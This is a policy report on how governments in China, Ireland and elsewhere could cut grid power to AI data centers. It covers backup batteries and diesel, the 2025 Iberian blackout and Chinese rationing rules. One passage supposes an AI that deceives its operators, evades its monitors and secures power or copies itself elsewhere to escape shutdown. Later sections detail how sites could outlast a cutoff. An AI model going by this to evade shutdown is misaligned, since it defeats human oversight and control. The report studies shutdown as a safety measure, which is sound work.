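# Cutting grid power to AI data centers in China, Ireland and other countries outside the United States

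## How a government could cut a data center's power, and where the computing is

The largest AI data centers use as much electricity as a city, and most buy it from a public grid. Governments own or closely regulate these grids, and many already have procedures for disconnecting large customers when power runs short or equipment fails. A government that decided to stop AI computing on its territory in an emergency could try to use the same procedures.

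How quickly and completely a cut in grid power would stop the computing in each country depends on who runs the grid, what the law lets them do to a paying customer, how the switching works and how much power the data center can generate itself. Governments wrote nearly all of the relevant rules for shortages and grid faults, so a cut aimed at AI would use them for a purpose their drafters didn't intend.

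### The path of the electricity and the path of an order

A transformer beside a power station raises the voltage of its electricity, typically to between 110,000 and 500,000 volts, so that transmission lines can carry the power a long way with small losses. Near the customer, a substation lowers the voltage again. A large data center often has its own substation, with two or more lines running into it so that a single fault does not cut off its power. On site, more transformers bring the voltage down to a few hundred volts. The current then passes through battery systems, which cover short interruptions, and distribution panels to the racks of chips. Smaller data centers connect to the local distribution network. In many countries, different companies run the transmission and distribution networks.

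Circuit breakers sit at the junctions along this route. Opening the breaker on a data center's own line cuts power only to that data center, while opening one further upstream also cuts power to whatever else shares the line, which may include homes or a hospital. High-voltage breakers open within about a tenth of a second of receiving the signal, but finding every breaker that has to be opened can take longer. The research group Epoch AI, which maps large AI sites from satellite images and permits, counts buildings as one data center if they share an owner or operator and are near each other, with 10 km as a rule of thumb, so a single entry on its map could easily have several grid connections.

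A minister, or a regulator with emergency powers, orders the grid operator to cut a data center's power. The grid operator is the body that balances supply and demand on the high-voltage network (in Europe, the transmission system operator). Engineers in its control room can open a breaker by remote command, pass the instruction to the local distribution company, or phone the data center and tell it to reduce its demand. If nobody can work the breaker remotely, a crew has to drive out to it.

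The order can stall at any of these handovers. The grid operator's lawyers may ask whether a law about electricity shortages applies when there is no shortage. Somebody also has to identify which breakers supply AI computing. Grid operators know how many megawatts each connection draws and who pays the bill, but they do not normally know whether the chips behind the meter are training a new model, answering questions or processing payroll.

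A government can have two kinds of control over a data center's grid power. Connection control is the power to decide whether, where and on what terms a new data center may join the grid. Operational control is the power to reduce or cut the supply of a data center that is already running. Most of the well-known cases of governments restricting data centers involve connection control. The World Economic Forum (2026) cites Ireland, where the grid operator has restricted new connections around Dublin, and Singapore, which lifted a moratorium on new data centers only after it had introduced strict efficiency standards. Neither measure switched off servers that were already running. Connection control affects how much computing a country will have in a few years, but it is of little help to a government that wants to stop something immediately.

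The terms a customer accepts on joining the grid may include a right to interrupt its power later, though. Hydro-Québec, the public utility of the Canadian province of Quebec, can require customers who buy power for blockchain computing to drop to 5 percent of their recent peak on two hours' notice. It can do this for up to 300 hours a year, which is twelve and a half days if used continuously.

### Speed and completeness

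Speed, for a power cut, means the time from the start of a government's decision until the computers stop. It has four parts:

stopping time = decision + notice + switching + backup life

In a hypothetical case, a cabinet needs six hours to agree on an order and issue it, the rules give the customer two hours' notice, the breaker opens in a fraction of a second, and the site's batteries and generators can run it for 48 hours. The computers stop after 56 hours. Abolishing the notice period would save two hours, while an order that also covered the generators would save up to 48. The stages also affect one another, since a data center can use two hours' notice to top up its fuel tanks or move work to another site.

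Completeness is the share of the targeted computing that stops and stays stopped, so it depends on how the target is defined. A single power cut could stop all the computing in one building, but that might be only a few percent of the computing across a company's whole fleet, or of the computing used by a model that runs in six countries. The share falls further once the company shifts the work elsewhere. Completeness also depends on how long the cut lasts, and emergency powers often lapse or come up for review.

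A partial power cut may not reduce a data center's computing, because data centers usually draw less than their full capacity. Epoch AI estimates that a whole facility needs 20 to 50 percent more power than its computing hardware alone, mainly for cooling, and that average consumption is typically 60 to 80 percent of capacity. A site with 100 MW of computing hardware and 30 percent overhead would have a capacity of 130 MW but draw between 78 and 104 MW on average. If a government ordered it to stay 20 percent below full capacity, the limit would be 104 MW, which the site could meet on an ordinary day without turning off any chips. To reduce computing, the government would have to measure the cut from the site's actual draw or make it very deep.

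Even a complete power cut only delays the work. A trained model is a large file of numbers, called weights, stored on drives that keep their contents without power. During training, engineers also save regular checkpoints, which are snapshots from which a run can resume. A sudden blackout erases the chips' working memory, so the developer loses only the progress since the last checkpoint. The run can resume when power returns, or immediately in another country if the developer keeps copies there. To make a model permanently unavailable, a government would have to seize or delete every copy, which it can't do by cutting power.

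### The case for electricity as a safety lever

Some people who work on AI safety think that gaining time could be very valuable, and that cutting power to data centers could be a way to do it. They argue that anyone with access can copy a model, and traders have smuggled chips across borders in quantity, but nobody can quickly move a site that draws several hundred megawatts. Such a site needs land, cooling, transformers, permits and a grid connection that takes years to get. They add that electricity is already subject to public control. Officials approve connections, grid operators monitor the load, and the law in many countries provides for disconnection in a crisis.

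If an AI system deceived its operators or got around the software that monitors it, other software controls might well fail too, since the system could tamper with them in similar ways. Breakers, fuel deliveries and the people who look after them are at least partly beyond its reach. The system would therefore have to secure its power supply, or copy itself elsewhere, before it could safely act openly, and these preparations would give people more chances to notice.

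Governments regulate the electric grid heavily, but whether they can disconnect a particular customer by the next morning depends on what each law says. Ulrik Horn, who describes himself as an expert in the electric grid, calls it "a powerful, current AI safety policy opportunity" and expects quick wins because so many government agencies already regulate it so heavily. That inference is shaky because a good deal of electricity regulation exists to guarantee supply, and a data center with a firm contract could invoke it against a disconnection.

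More cautious advocates concede that the approach has many weaknesses. Developers can build their own gas turbines, spread the work over many small sites, move it abroad or label it as ordinary cloud computing. The data center that houses a dangerous system may also run hospital records or bank payments. A sudden shutdown could destroy evidence of what the system had been doing. Governments could use shutdowns against political opponents. Energy regulators have no expertise in judging AI models and would need another authority to tell them when to act. These advocates therefore propose electricity cutoffs as one layer of defense, alongside model testing, chip controls and oversight of cloud providers.

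The disagreement is mostly about whether dangerous computing will stay large, visible and dependent on the grid. The trend in size favors the advocates for now. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reports that the record power capacity of a single AI data center has doubled every ten months since mid-2024. But the advocates' argument is stronger for training than for use. Training a frontier model (one of the most capable of its time) takes a huge cluster running for weeks or months, whereas a copy of the finished model can run on a small fraction of those chips, in a building that wouldn't stand out to a grid operator.

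### Where the computing is

Most of the world's AI computing is in the United States, which limits what all other governments could achieve together. *Geopolitics of AI*, published by Epoch AI, estimated in October 2026 that the United States had 72 percent of the AI computing capacity that has come into use since 2022. It put China's share at about 10 percent, counting the chips China makes itself. The estimate rests largely on customs records, which are a good source because Taiwanese plants package nearly all advanced AI chips. The gap is widening. The United States took 78 percent of the new capacity in the first half of 2026, according to *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距* (何, 2026), a Taiwanese news report on the same estimate. If every other government cut power to all the AI data centers in its territory on the same day, and none of the work moved, more than a quarter of the world's AI computing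 would stop.

China's share of the world's AI computing depends heavily on how it is measured. China has about 18 percent of the chips, but many of them are weaker models. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast*, part of a scenario project about Europe's future in AI, starts from Epoch's separate database of chip owners and estimates China's share at about 11 percent in gigawatts of power. Measured in H100-equivalents (the output of one Nvidia H100, a standard AI chip), the share is around 5 percent, so Chinese AI hardware uses more than twice the world average in electricity for the same computing. The gigawatt figure is more useful for questions about the grid. Europe 2031 puts AI data centers worldwide at about 30 GW at the start of 2026, so China's part would have been a little over 3 GW.

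All of these numbers may be too low. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer* states that its Chinese total leaves out smuggled chips. Epoch's median estimate elsewhere is that smugglers had brought in the equivalent of 660,000 H100s by the end of 2025, with a range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The median would be roughly a third of China's total AI computing power, smuggled chips included, and counting it would raise China's share from 5 percent to about 7.5 percent. Economists at the Federal Reserve (2026) likewise treat their figures for Chinese AI clusters as lower bounds, since they could count only systems that someone had verified. Officials in Beijing may know far more than foreign researchers do, but a power cut could still miss smuggled chips, because their owners have a strong reason to keep them off any list. A cut inside China would also not affect servers that Chinese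 companies rent in other countries.

China's known sites are also small by American standards. *US dominates world's largest AI data centers as China places three in* (Liang, 2026) reports that China had three of the sixty or so largest AI data centers in Epoch's count that summer. Huawei runs a large data center at Horinger in Inner Mongolia, using its own Ascend chips. *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap* (Cottier, 2026) estimates that it has 7 percent of the computing capacity of Colossus 2, the SpaceX site in Tennessee that tops Epoch's list.

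Europe 2031 estimates that Europe has about 5 percent of the world's AI computing, most of it in the Nordic countries. The project expects around 2 GW in Europe by the end of 2026 and almost 21 GW by 2031, with 37 percent of that in France and 9 percent each in Norway and Germany. That forecast optimistically assumes that companies will build most of what they have announced. Even larger projects have been announced elsewhere, including one of 5 GW in the United Arab Emirates and projects of 3 GW each in India and South Korea. The largest AI data center outside the United States that Epoch AI currently tracks is DayOne Nusajaya, in the Malaysian state of Johor. A late November version of Epoch's data listed it at 473 MW of computing hardware, the fifth largest in the world.

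Such rankings are incomplete and approximate. Epoch's list had 99 sites with 15.7 GW of computing hardware at the end of November, but Epoch estimates that its database covers only 46 percent of the world's AI computing, with a plausible range of 30 to 79 percent. Most of the sites in it are American. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) says that about four in five of its figures for single sites are within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. It also warns that data centers under 100 MW are hard to find and together use a significant amount of power. A government that relied on a list of the largest sites would miss these smaller ones.

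National electricity statistics differ greatly from these figures because they count data centers of every kind. In Ireland, data centers used almost a quarter of all electricity in 2025, and their consumption rose 10 percent that year, according to official statistics in The Irish Times' *Data centres account for almost one quarter of Irish electricity usage in* (2026). China's share is far smaller. The magazine New Energy World puts worldwide data center consumption in 2025 at 788 TWh, with some 40 percent of it in the United States, which leaves about 470 TWh for all other countries. China uses more than 10,000 TWh of electricity a year. Even if every data center outside the United States were in China, they would use less than 5 percent of its electricity, and the true figure is probably nearer 1 or 2 percent. For the European Union, the usual estimates are around 2 to 3 percent.

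A high share of this kind is weak evidence that a country has much AI computing. Ordinary cloud data centers store files, host websites and run business software, mostly on general-purpose processors, while AI clusters connect thousands of specialized chips to work on one job. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) counts 5,427 data centers in the United States alone, and most of them are very different from Colossus 2. Europe 2031 expects that general cloud sites, and sites that rent space to many companies, hold only a small amount of AI capacity. If that is right, and if most European AI computing is in the Nordics, then the data centers that use a quarter of Ireland's electricity largely run ordinary online services.

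A data center full of AI chips may do no frontier training. In May 2026 Epoch AI judged that most of the world's AI computing probably does not go to frontier developers, and one site can split its chips among many users and jobs. So a country with a disciplined grid operator, clear emergency law and many data centers could cut power to all of them within the hour and interrupt hardly any of the training the order was meant to stop. Johor, where one site is nearly half a gigawatt, could matter more to such an order than all of Dublin.

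## What keeps running after the grid supply is cut

A data center usually keeps running when the breaker on its line opens. Owners install batteries and diesel generators because even good grids fail, and the equipment works the same way whether a storm or a minister's order cut the supply. In the hypothetical case above, backup power accounted for 48 of the 56 hours before the computers stopped. Real sites can run without the grid for anywhere from a few seconds to indefinitely, depending on what the owner has built.

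### Batteries, generators and diesel

The batteries are part of an uninterruptible power supply, or UPS. Power Magazine reports that a UPS takes over within milliseconds and usually lasts a few minutes, though some have enough batteries for a couple of hours. This gives the generators time to start, which takes about 10 seconds according to Himoinsa, a manufacturer. If they fail to start, the operator has only until the batteries run out to fix them or shut the computers down cleanly.

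Once the generators take over, the diesel in the tanks limits how long a site can run. Power Magazine puts this at one to three days without refueling, while the news site BeBeez puts it at 24 to 48 hours. Both figures are industry-wide rules of thumb.

Conventional data centers usually have enough generators to power the whole site. Latitude Media's *The data center boom is a diesel generator boom* reports that large sites often have hundreds of generators, each with a capacity of 2 to 4 MW. An Amazon data center in Manassas, Virginia, has 93 generators of 2.5 MW each, or about 230 MW in total.

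### How far 48 hours of fuel can stretch

Take a data center that draws 100 MW and stores enough diesel to run at that level for 48 hours. Its tanks hold the equivalent of

100 MW × 48 h = 4,800 MWh

of electricity. If the operator turns off most of the chips and draws only 30 MW, the same fuel lasts 4,800 ÷ 30 = 160 hours, or six days and sixteen hours. The operator would do best to switch off about two-thirds of the generators and run the others near full power, because diesel engines burn more fuel per kilowatt-hour at low load.

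A liter of diesel contains about 10 kWh of energy, and a large generator turns roughly 40 percent of it into electricity, so each kilowatt-hour takes about 0.25 liters. The full tanks would therefore hold 1.2 million liters, or nearly 1.4 million if the generators reach only 35 percent. At full load the site burns 600,000 liters a day, or about 17 road tankers of 35,000 liters each. At 30 MW it needs about five a day, which would be much easier to arrange and harder for police watching the gate to notice.

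Running at low load doesn't increase the total computing the fuel can support, but it lets the operator choose which computing to keep. If the operator stops all training and keeps a single finished model in use, drawing 5 MW, the fuel lasts 40 days. With 30 percent overhead for cooling and other equipment, about 3.8 MW would reach the computing hardware. Epoch AI's *Microsoft Fairwater Atlanta* lists a site with 321 MW of computing hardware and computing capacity equivalent to 374,000 H100s. At that ratio, 3.8 MW would run the equivalent of about 4,500 H100s, which is plenty for many copies of a large model. A grid cut could therefore end a big training run within days and still leave a particular model running at the same site for over a month.

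### AI halls without generators

Some AI data centers have far less backup than this. Microsoft's *Infinite scale* (2025) announced the company's Fairwater site near Atlanta, which is the one in Epoch's listing. Microsoft chose the location for its reliable grid power and decided that the AI chips there could do without on-site generation, UPS systems and dual-corded distribution (two separate power feeds to the equipment). It puts the power's availability at 99.99 percent, which allows for about 53 minutes of interruption a year. The site has some energy storage, but it is there to smooth out the swings in demand that large jobs cause. If the utility cut the power, the AI chips would probably stop within seconds.

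This saving makes sense for training, since a job can resume from its last checkpoint. An occasional lost hour may cost less than hundreds of generators that almost never run. The saving is riskier for a service that people use all day. But Microsoft designed Fairwater for a mix of work, so a power cut there could interrupt more than training.

Other developers still buy generators. Plans for one data center in Project Rainier, which Anthropic is building with Amazon, include 238 emergency diesel generators, according to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers*. At two to four megawatts each, they would supply roughly 480 to 950 MW. Backup is therefore less predictable at AI halls than at cloud halls, where full backup is the norm. Both examples are American, and it is unclear how many operators in Asia and Europe have followed Microsoft. If many do, the newest and largest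 training sites will be the easiest to stop by cutting grid power.

### The Iberian blackout of 28 April 2025

The grids of Spain and Portugal collapsed at 12:33 p.m. on a Monday, an unplanned test for the region's data centers. Beck Peccoz (2025), in *Portugal and Spain blackout and its recovery*, describes the day from the viewpoint of ESpanix, a Spanish internet exchange where networks pass traffic to one another. The grid lost 15 gigawatts within five seconds, and recovery took up to 18 hours in some areas. Chemistry World's *Research centres weather unprecedented blackout in Spain and Portugal* reports that some regions were without power for almost 24 hours.

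The main data centers kept running "with one notable exception", which Beck Peccoz does not name. Small data centers were among the services that failed as the hours passed. Spain had 156 operational data centers at the time and Portugal 41, according to BeBeez, but nobody seems to have published how many of the 197 stayed up. The evidence comes from individual operators and from network traffic. Occentus Network's *Comunicado Cero electrico 28042025* (2025), a statement by a Spanish hosting company, reports that the company's site switched to backup power at 12:33 and kept every service available through an outage of more than ten hours. Vodafone Spain's data centers also stayed on, according to another BeBeez report, while its mobile network fell to 70 percent of capacity.

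Internet traffic fell much more than the number of working servers did. The Internet Society's *When the lights went out* found that traffic at four exchanges dropped by 33 to 70 percent within minutes, then settled at about its usual overnight level. Homes and offices that had lost power sent fewer requests to the servers, but the routers and data centers behind the exchanges kept working.

Fuel limited the smaller sites, mainly because it was hard to move. Filling stations had no electricity for their pumps and traffic jams blocked the roads, so tankers couldn't refill or get through. One small data center in Madrid with a single generator took fuel from its employees' cars and had 20 minutes' worth left when the grid came back. A public water company got its tanker through only with a police escort. According to Mondragon University's *Impact of the blackout on the Basque business community*,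 hospitals faced the same problem because their generators depended on deliveries and few filling stations were open. Some reserves were short to begin with. The generators at a high-security biology laboratory in Madrid could run for eight hours before drawing on extra diesel stored there, according to SINC, a Spanish science news agency.

A well-run data center can evidently operate without the grid for most of a day. The Madrid blackout is weak evidence about a longer cut, because power came back before a tank with 24 to 48 hours of fuel would have run out. A cut aimed at a few AI sites would also leave filling stations, phones and traffic lights working, so an operator could order fuel much more easily than anyone in Madrid could that afternoon. A government that wanted to stop the computers would have to block the fuel deliveries itself.

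### Chinese data centers with their own wind and solar plants

A data center that has its own power plant may not need diesel. China is encouraging dedicated wind and solar plants for large electricity users. In May 2025, the National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), the country's main planning agency, and the National Energy Administration issued *关于有序推动绿电直连发展有关事项的通知*, usually known as document 650. Under this notice, a wind, solar or biomass plant supplies one customer through a dedicated line instead of feeding the public grid. The notice sets general rules for all kinds of users and doesn't mention computing.

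Document 650 allows both grid-connected and off-grid projects. In a grid-connected project, the power plant connects on the customer's side of the boundary with the grid, and the plant and customer count as a single connection. Each year, the project must get at least 30 percent of its electricity from its own plants, rising to at least 35 percent by 2030, and it can buy the rest from the grid. The aim is therefore to use more renewable power close to where it is generated, not to make customers independent of the grid in an emergency.

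Rules for direct supply have spread quickly. Shanghai Municipal Government's *Shanghai accelerates development of green power direct connection* (2026) counts 24 provincial-level regions with implementing rules. Another national notice in 2026, which GMT8 Press published in English, extended the arrangement to groups of users and kept the 30 percent minimum. Inner Mongolia Autonomous Region's *内蒙古自治区有序推动多用户绿电直连项目开发建设实施方案（试行）* (2026), its version for groups, gives computing facilities priority. The region is in northern China and has abundant wind and several large computing hubs.

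Data centers with a dedicated solar plant can still depend heavily on the grid, as in Zhongwei, a desert city in Ningxia. The state-owned power company China Datang opened a 500 MW solar plant there in May 2026, with four dedicated 110,000-volt lines to a cluster of data centers. pv magazine's *China Datang brings online 500 MW solar farm* (2026) reports an expected output of 970 GWh a year. The company says this is roughly half of the cluster's demand, but it is closer to 42 percent of the projected 2.29 TWh a year. The data centers buy the rest on the electricity market. Datang also planned to add 1.5 GW of wind power by September, which would raise the expected output to 4.3 TWh a year, almost twice the demand.

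Even if a site's own wind and solar plants generated more electricity over a year than it used, they wouldn't keep the computers running through a windless night. Zha, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *算电协同*, a report by the brokerage Huayuan Securities, estimated that a 1,000 MW AI data center would need 1,200 MW of wind, 1,740 MW of solar and 3,056 MWh of batteries to get half its electricity from its own plants. They assumed that the site uses the equivalent of 7,000 hours at full power each year, which is an average of about 800 MW, so full batteries alone would run it for just under four hours. The brokerage recommends shares in the sector and has no obvious reason to underestimate the equipment needed.

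Such a site could also shut down at noon on a sunny day, because most wind and solar plants connect through grid-following inverters. These electronic devices match their output to a voltage already present on the line and shut down when it disappears. To run as an island, a site needs generators or grid-forming inverters, which can set the voltage and frequency, as well as controls that balance supply and demand from second to second. *A Phased Development Framework Enabling Islanded Operation of Sustainable AI Data Centers* (Ghosh, Mohammed and Sadi, 2026) includes both kinds of inverter in its design for AI sites that can separate from the grid. Zha and colleagues see the stability of direct supply as an unsolved problem and recommend new transformers with grid-forming ability. A Chinese site without such equipment would fall back on its UPS and diesel.

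A grid cut would not affect off-grid projects. Inner Mongolia's rules for single users, *内蒙古自治区单一电力用户绿电直连项目开发建设实施方案（试行）* (2026), require off-grid projects to be able to run independently, with no electrical link to the public grid. The rules also open direct supply to all existing and new computing projects in the Horinger cluster, where Huawei has a large data center, so an off-grid AI site there would be legal. However, none of the better-documented Chinese projects appears to be off-grid. SMM's *The first direct connection project of green electricity for data centers nationwide* (2025) describes that first project, which opened at Ulanqab in Inner Mongolia in July 2025, as integrating generation, grid, load and storage. At Envision's newer AI hub in the same city, direct supply was still a plan when the site opened in August 2026, according to Lu's *Envision Turns Wind Power Into AI Power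 in Northern China* (2026). Techstrong.it reports that a China Telecom AI data center in Zhongwei runs entirely on directly connected renewables. The report doesn't mention whether the site keeps a grid connection for calm nights, but it very likely does.

The state would have other ways to control these plants. Document 650 puts grid-connected projects under the grid's dispatchers, the control-room staff who schedule generation. Projects must let the dispatchers see and adjust their equipment. The dispatchers normally have to follow the project's chosen schedule, but may depart from it in a sudden event that threatens the safety of the public power system. A dangerous AI model wouldn't obviously count as such an event. But Datang is state-owned, so the government could tell it to turn off the plant.

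### Permits, running hours and fuel

A government that cuts the grid supply could also try to stop the generators, and environmental permits look like a convenient way to do it. European Union law requires a permit for combustion plants that can burn at least 50 MW of fuel in total, which corresponds to about 20 MW of electricity from diesel generators. A 100 MW data center with full backup would be well above this. In Ireland, the Environmental Protection Agency issues the license. In Germany, state authorities approve such plants under the Federal Immission Control Act and can halt a plant that breaks the conditions of its approval.

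The permits allow the generators to run during a power cut, so an agency that wanted to stop them would need to find a breach or change the conditions, and the operator could go to court. The permit files might be more useful as information, since a government can learn from them how many generators a site has before it decides to cut the power.

Limits on running hours are too generous to matter in the first days. The EU's Medium Combustion Plant Directive of 2015 lets member states exempt engines from its emission limits if they run for no more than 500 hours a year, averaged over several years. That allows almost 21 days of continuous running, while the tanks in the example above would be empty after two days. American rules can be much tighter. Epoch AI notes that plants emitting more than 100 tons of pollutants a year face major permitting requirements under the Clean Air Act, and that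 gigawatt-scale diesel generation may reach this level within a few hours. Even then, the operator would risk a fine, but the engines wouldn't shut down automatically.

Controls on fuel would work better, but only once the tanks are empty. Ireland's Fuels (Control of Supplies) Acts of 1971 and 1982 let a minister control the supply and distribution of fuel after the government declares that the common good requires it. Germany's Energy Security Act of 1975 allows rationing when the energy supply is in danger. Both countries passed these laws with oil shortages in mind. The Irish law seems easier to apply to an AI emergency, because "the common good" is broader than a threat to the energy supply.

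Of the three countries, China probably has the most control over diesel. Diesel has been on its list of hazardous chemicals since 2023, which gives safety officials a reason to inspect large stores of it. More important, state-owned companies refine and sell most of the country's fuel, so Beijing could have their managers stop deliveries to a particular address without making a formal declaration. A private supplier could still sell to the data center, and stopping deliveries would not affect the fuel already on site. To cut backup power quickly, a government in any of the three countries would have to order the operator to turn off the generators and send someone to make sure it happened.

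### Minutes, days or no effect

A grid cut alone would stop an AI hall built like Microsoft's in Atlanta within seconds. It would stop a hall with batteries but no working generators in minutes, or in a couple of hours if the batteries are unusually large. Most Chinese sites with dedicated solar and wind plants can be treated as ordinary data centers here, because they have a grid connection and probably can't run on their own plants without it.

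An ordinary data center with full fuel tanks would run on its generators for one to three days at full load, or three to ten days at 30 percent load. Regular fuel deliveries could keep it running until a generator broke down or somebody stopped the tankers. A grid cut would therefore be nearly useless against such a site if a government needed the computers off by the evening, unless its order also covered the generators.

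A grid cutoff would barely affect sites that normally generate their own electricity. So far, most of these are in the United States. Axios' *Cracks appear in the vision of off-grid AI data centers* (2026) cites a count of 12 projects there with on-site power as their main supply and 10.6 GW of announced capacity. Such sites may become more common elsewhere, as some Gulf campuses will have their own power plants and Ireland now requires large new data centers to provide generation or storage. Most on-site plants burn gas, which usually arrives by pipeline, and a government can refuse a pipeline or close its valves. In July 2026, New Mexico's top land official rejected a pipeline meant to supply fuel cells at a 2.5 GW data center campus for Oracle and OpenAI. Closing the valves may still not shut down a working site. When an off-grid data center in Virginia lost its gas turbines for 24 hours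 the same month, it ran on its diesel generators.

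## China: who can order a cut and how it reaches the customer

Control over cutting power to a data center in China is divided among several bodies. Three state-owned companies run the grid, provincial governments decide when to ration electricity, and city officials choose which customers must use less. State ownership probably makes the grid companies quicker to obey government orders.

### Three companies and five levels of control rooms

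State Grid covers most of the country, including Beijing, Shanghai and Ningxia. China Southern Power Grid serves Guangdong, Guangxi, Yunnan, Guizhou and Hainan. The central government controls both. Inner Mongolia Power belongs to the regional government and runs the grid in western Inner Mongolia, which includes Ulanqab and Huawei's site at Horinger. An order to stop the country's main AI sites would therefore have to go to all three companies.

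The NDRC, the central planning agency, supervises the companies and sets their charges, but does not operate any breakers. It addressed its 2023 notice on transmission and distribution tariffs to each of the three companies separately. Below the NDRC, each province has its own department for electricity, and the choice of department varies. Shenzhen and Shaanxi use their development and reform commissions, while Shanghai uses its Commission of Economy and Informatization. A 2023 notice on electricity markets from the NDRC and the National Energy Administration also lists Beijing's Urban Management Commission among its addressees.

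Dispatchers in the grid companies' dispatch centers can open the breakers. Under the Grid Dispatch Regulations of 1993, the centers form five levels, from national to county, and each level must follow instructions from the one above. This chain is the closest thing China has to a central switch. Dispatchers at adjacent levels talk daily, so an order from a company's headquarters could probably reach a city control room in well under an hour.

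Finding the right breakers could take longer, because Chinese grid operators can't see what the computers at a site are doing either. Yicai Global's *China's Power-Hungry AI Data Centers Could Help Ease Grid Strain, Experts Say* (2026) quotes Wang Zesen of State Grid's research institute for northern Hebei as saying that nobody has settled how operators, investors and regulators should share that information. The western province of Qinghai has gone further than most. *青海完成迎峰度夏跨省算力调度验证* (王 and 陈, 2026) reports that the State Grid company there receives computing and power data from five main data centers and monitors 18,000 servers almost in real time. Even this data may not reveal what a model is or who is training it.

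### The national rules for rationing electricity

China already has a routine way of making large customers use less power, called load management. It combines demand response, in which customers agree to cut their use for money, with orderly power use (youxu yongdian), under which listed firms must reduce or shift their use. The authorities apply these compulsory limits in tiers as a shortage gets worse.

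The NDRC's *电力负荷管理办法（2023年版）* sets the national rules, which took effect on 1 October 2023 and run for five years. Each provincial electricity department prepares an annual plan with the grid company, gets the provincial government's agreement and reports the plan to the NDRC. Cities and counties then choose the customers and the amount each must cut. In a shortage, the provincial department reports to the provincial government and then starts orderly power use. It also reports to the NDRC, but the rules do not require the NDRC's approval.

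The lists must cover at least 30 percent of the highest load the area has ever recorded, in six tiers of 5 percent. If an area has too few suitable customers, its plan must include everyone outside the protected categories. National demand reached 1,551 GW on 14 July 2026, according to *高温大考下的城市“隐形电厂”* (康, 2026), and 30 percent of that is 465 GW. Yicai Global reports that China's computing centers used 170 TWh in 2025, an average of about 19 GW. The lists therefore cover more than twenty times the average load of all the country's data centers.

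The rules also restrict orderly power use to foreseeable shortages that remain after extra generation, market purchases and demand response. Officials may not use rationing in a way that disrupts normal life and production, and those who break the rules face discipline. A provincial official who put an AI company on a rationing list when power was plentiful would be misusing the procedure, unless someone higher up had ordered it.

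### One shortage in Shenzhen

Shenzhen, the technology center next to Hong Kong, shows how the national rules reach individual customers. The city's plan for 2026 is the Shenzhen Development and Reform Commission's *深圳市2026年电力负荷管理实施方案*. It uses the city's record load of 24.01 GW as a base and lists customers that together account for 30 percent of it, or about 7.2 GW, in tiers of roughly 1.2 GW each.

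The plan divides customers into two main groups. Ordinary factories with steady production take turns closing for whole days. Firms that must run continuously but can briefly reduce their load belong to a peak-avoidance group, which includes the city's hundred largest industrial companies and commercial and other users. A data center on the list would most likely be in the second group.

| Tier | Shortfall | Factories that take turns closing | Peak-avoidance group |
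| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Up to 1.2 GW | Demand response only | Demand response only |
| 2 | 1.2 to 2.4 GW | Up to two days closed a week | Cut of at least 20% |
| 3 | 2.4 to 3.6 GW | Up to three days | Cut of at least 30% |
| 4 | 3.6 to 4.8 GW | Up to four days | One day closed if needed, 30% cut on three others |
| 5 | 4.8 to 6.0 GW | Five days | One day closed if needed, 40% cut on four others |
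| 6 | 6.0 to 7.2 GW | Six days | One day closed if needed, 40% cut on five others |

Suppose forecasters on a Thursday in July expect Shenzhen to be 2 GW short of power on the Friday of the following week. That shortfall is 8 percent of the record load, so it falls in tier 2. The provincial grid company publishes its outlook by noon and sends the city its weekly plan by 2:30 p.m. By 5:30 the next afternoon, the Shenzhen Power Supply Bureau, China Southern's local company, has drawn up next week's list of customers and has to contact each of them. Customers should get a warning seven days ahead.

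The bureau fixes the arrangements by 3 p.m. on the day before the shortage and sends the details by text message. It can revise the figures until 9 a.m. the next day. The plan calls for at least 1.2 GW of demand response, which leaves about 0.8 GW for compulsory measures. Factories in the Friday and Wednesday groups stop production and use only the electricity they need for safety, and the peak-avoidance firms cut at least 20 percent.

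The plan's term for this cut, *jianrong*, literally means reducing capacity. If inspectors measured the cut from contracted capacity, many data centers would comply on an ordinary day. The plan doesn't close any peak-avoidance firm for a full day until tier 4, when the city is at least 3.6 GW short.

If a customer ignores the messages, the bureau phones and then limits its power for 48 hours. For the hundred largest industrial companies, commercial customers and other users, a district team visits first, and the bureau limits their supply only if they still refuse after at least two visits. The plan allows the bureau to end supply altogether if a customer refuses outright. A customer whose refusal leads to a forced cut bears the resulting losses.

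The bureau can enforce many of these limits remotely. The national rules call for devices that measure and control load at every customer connected at 10,000 volts or more (6,000 in some places), although the companies are still installing them. Shenzhen wants remote control over at least 20 percent of its maximum load, or about 4.8 GW. But customers may not connect their safety load, the minimum supply that prevents injuries or serious damage to equipment, to these devices. A data center could try to classify some of its cooling and fire protection as safety load. To cut all grid power to the site, the dispatchers would have to open the breakers on the grid's side.

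They can do that much faster than on the weekly timetable. When the province issues a red signal, the bureau has 30 minutes to get the whole city's demand below its quota, if necessary by disconnecting lines. If a power station or major line fails and there is no time to organize customers, the dispatchers immediately disconnect lines in the order of a list they prepared earlier. The national rules waive the usual day's notice in such emergencies. The 30-minute limit means the control room must be ready to disconnect large loads within minutes, but it applies to the city's total demand, so it isn't evidence of how soon a particular data center would lose power.

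Shenzhen requires at least two drills a year, though some can be tabletop exercises. Under its plan, staff should also avoid disconnecting lines except after accidents and other events beyond their control. China's power rationing in 2021 is better evidence of how officials behave under pressure than any of these documents.

### Where data centers stand in the queue

Neither the national rules nor the Shenzhen plan lists data centers among the customers to protect or those to restrict first. A data center's priority depends on who owns it and what it does.

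The national list of protected users includes government and military offices, telecommunications, transport, hospitals, banks, schools, water and heating, homes, farming and "national key projects". A China Telecom data center could claim protection as telecommunications, and a bank's data center could claim it as part of a financial institution. Alibaba would have a weaker case for a hall of AI chips, unless it was part of a key project. The Shenzhen plan adds companies at key points in important supply chains, which might help a firm that supplies computing to many others.

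Some cities offer more protection. *2023年上海市迎峰度冬有序用电方案* (2024), the Shanghai Commission of Economy and Informatization's plan for the winter of 2023, gave priority to strategic emerging industries, important users and small specialized firms. Chinese industrial policy treats AI as a strategic emerging industry, so an AI company in Shanghai could probably have qualified for priority.

The first firms that officials restrict include those that exceed mandatory limits on energy use per unit of output, so an inefficient data center might be cut early. Shanghai's Commission of Economy and Informatization (2026) included computing facilities with more than 800 standard racks in its inspections under these limits. Provinces can also set their own order. Shaanxi's draft rules on load management start with energy-intensive, highly polluting firms and with air conditioning. None of these criteria depends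 on whether a model is dangerous, and most of them would not put an efficient new training cluster among the first to be cut.

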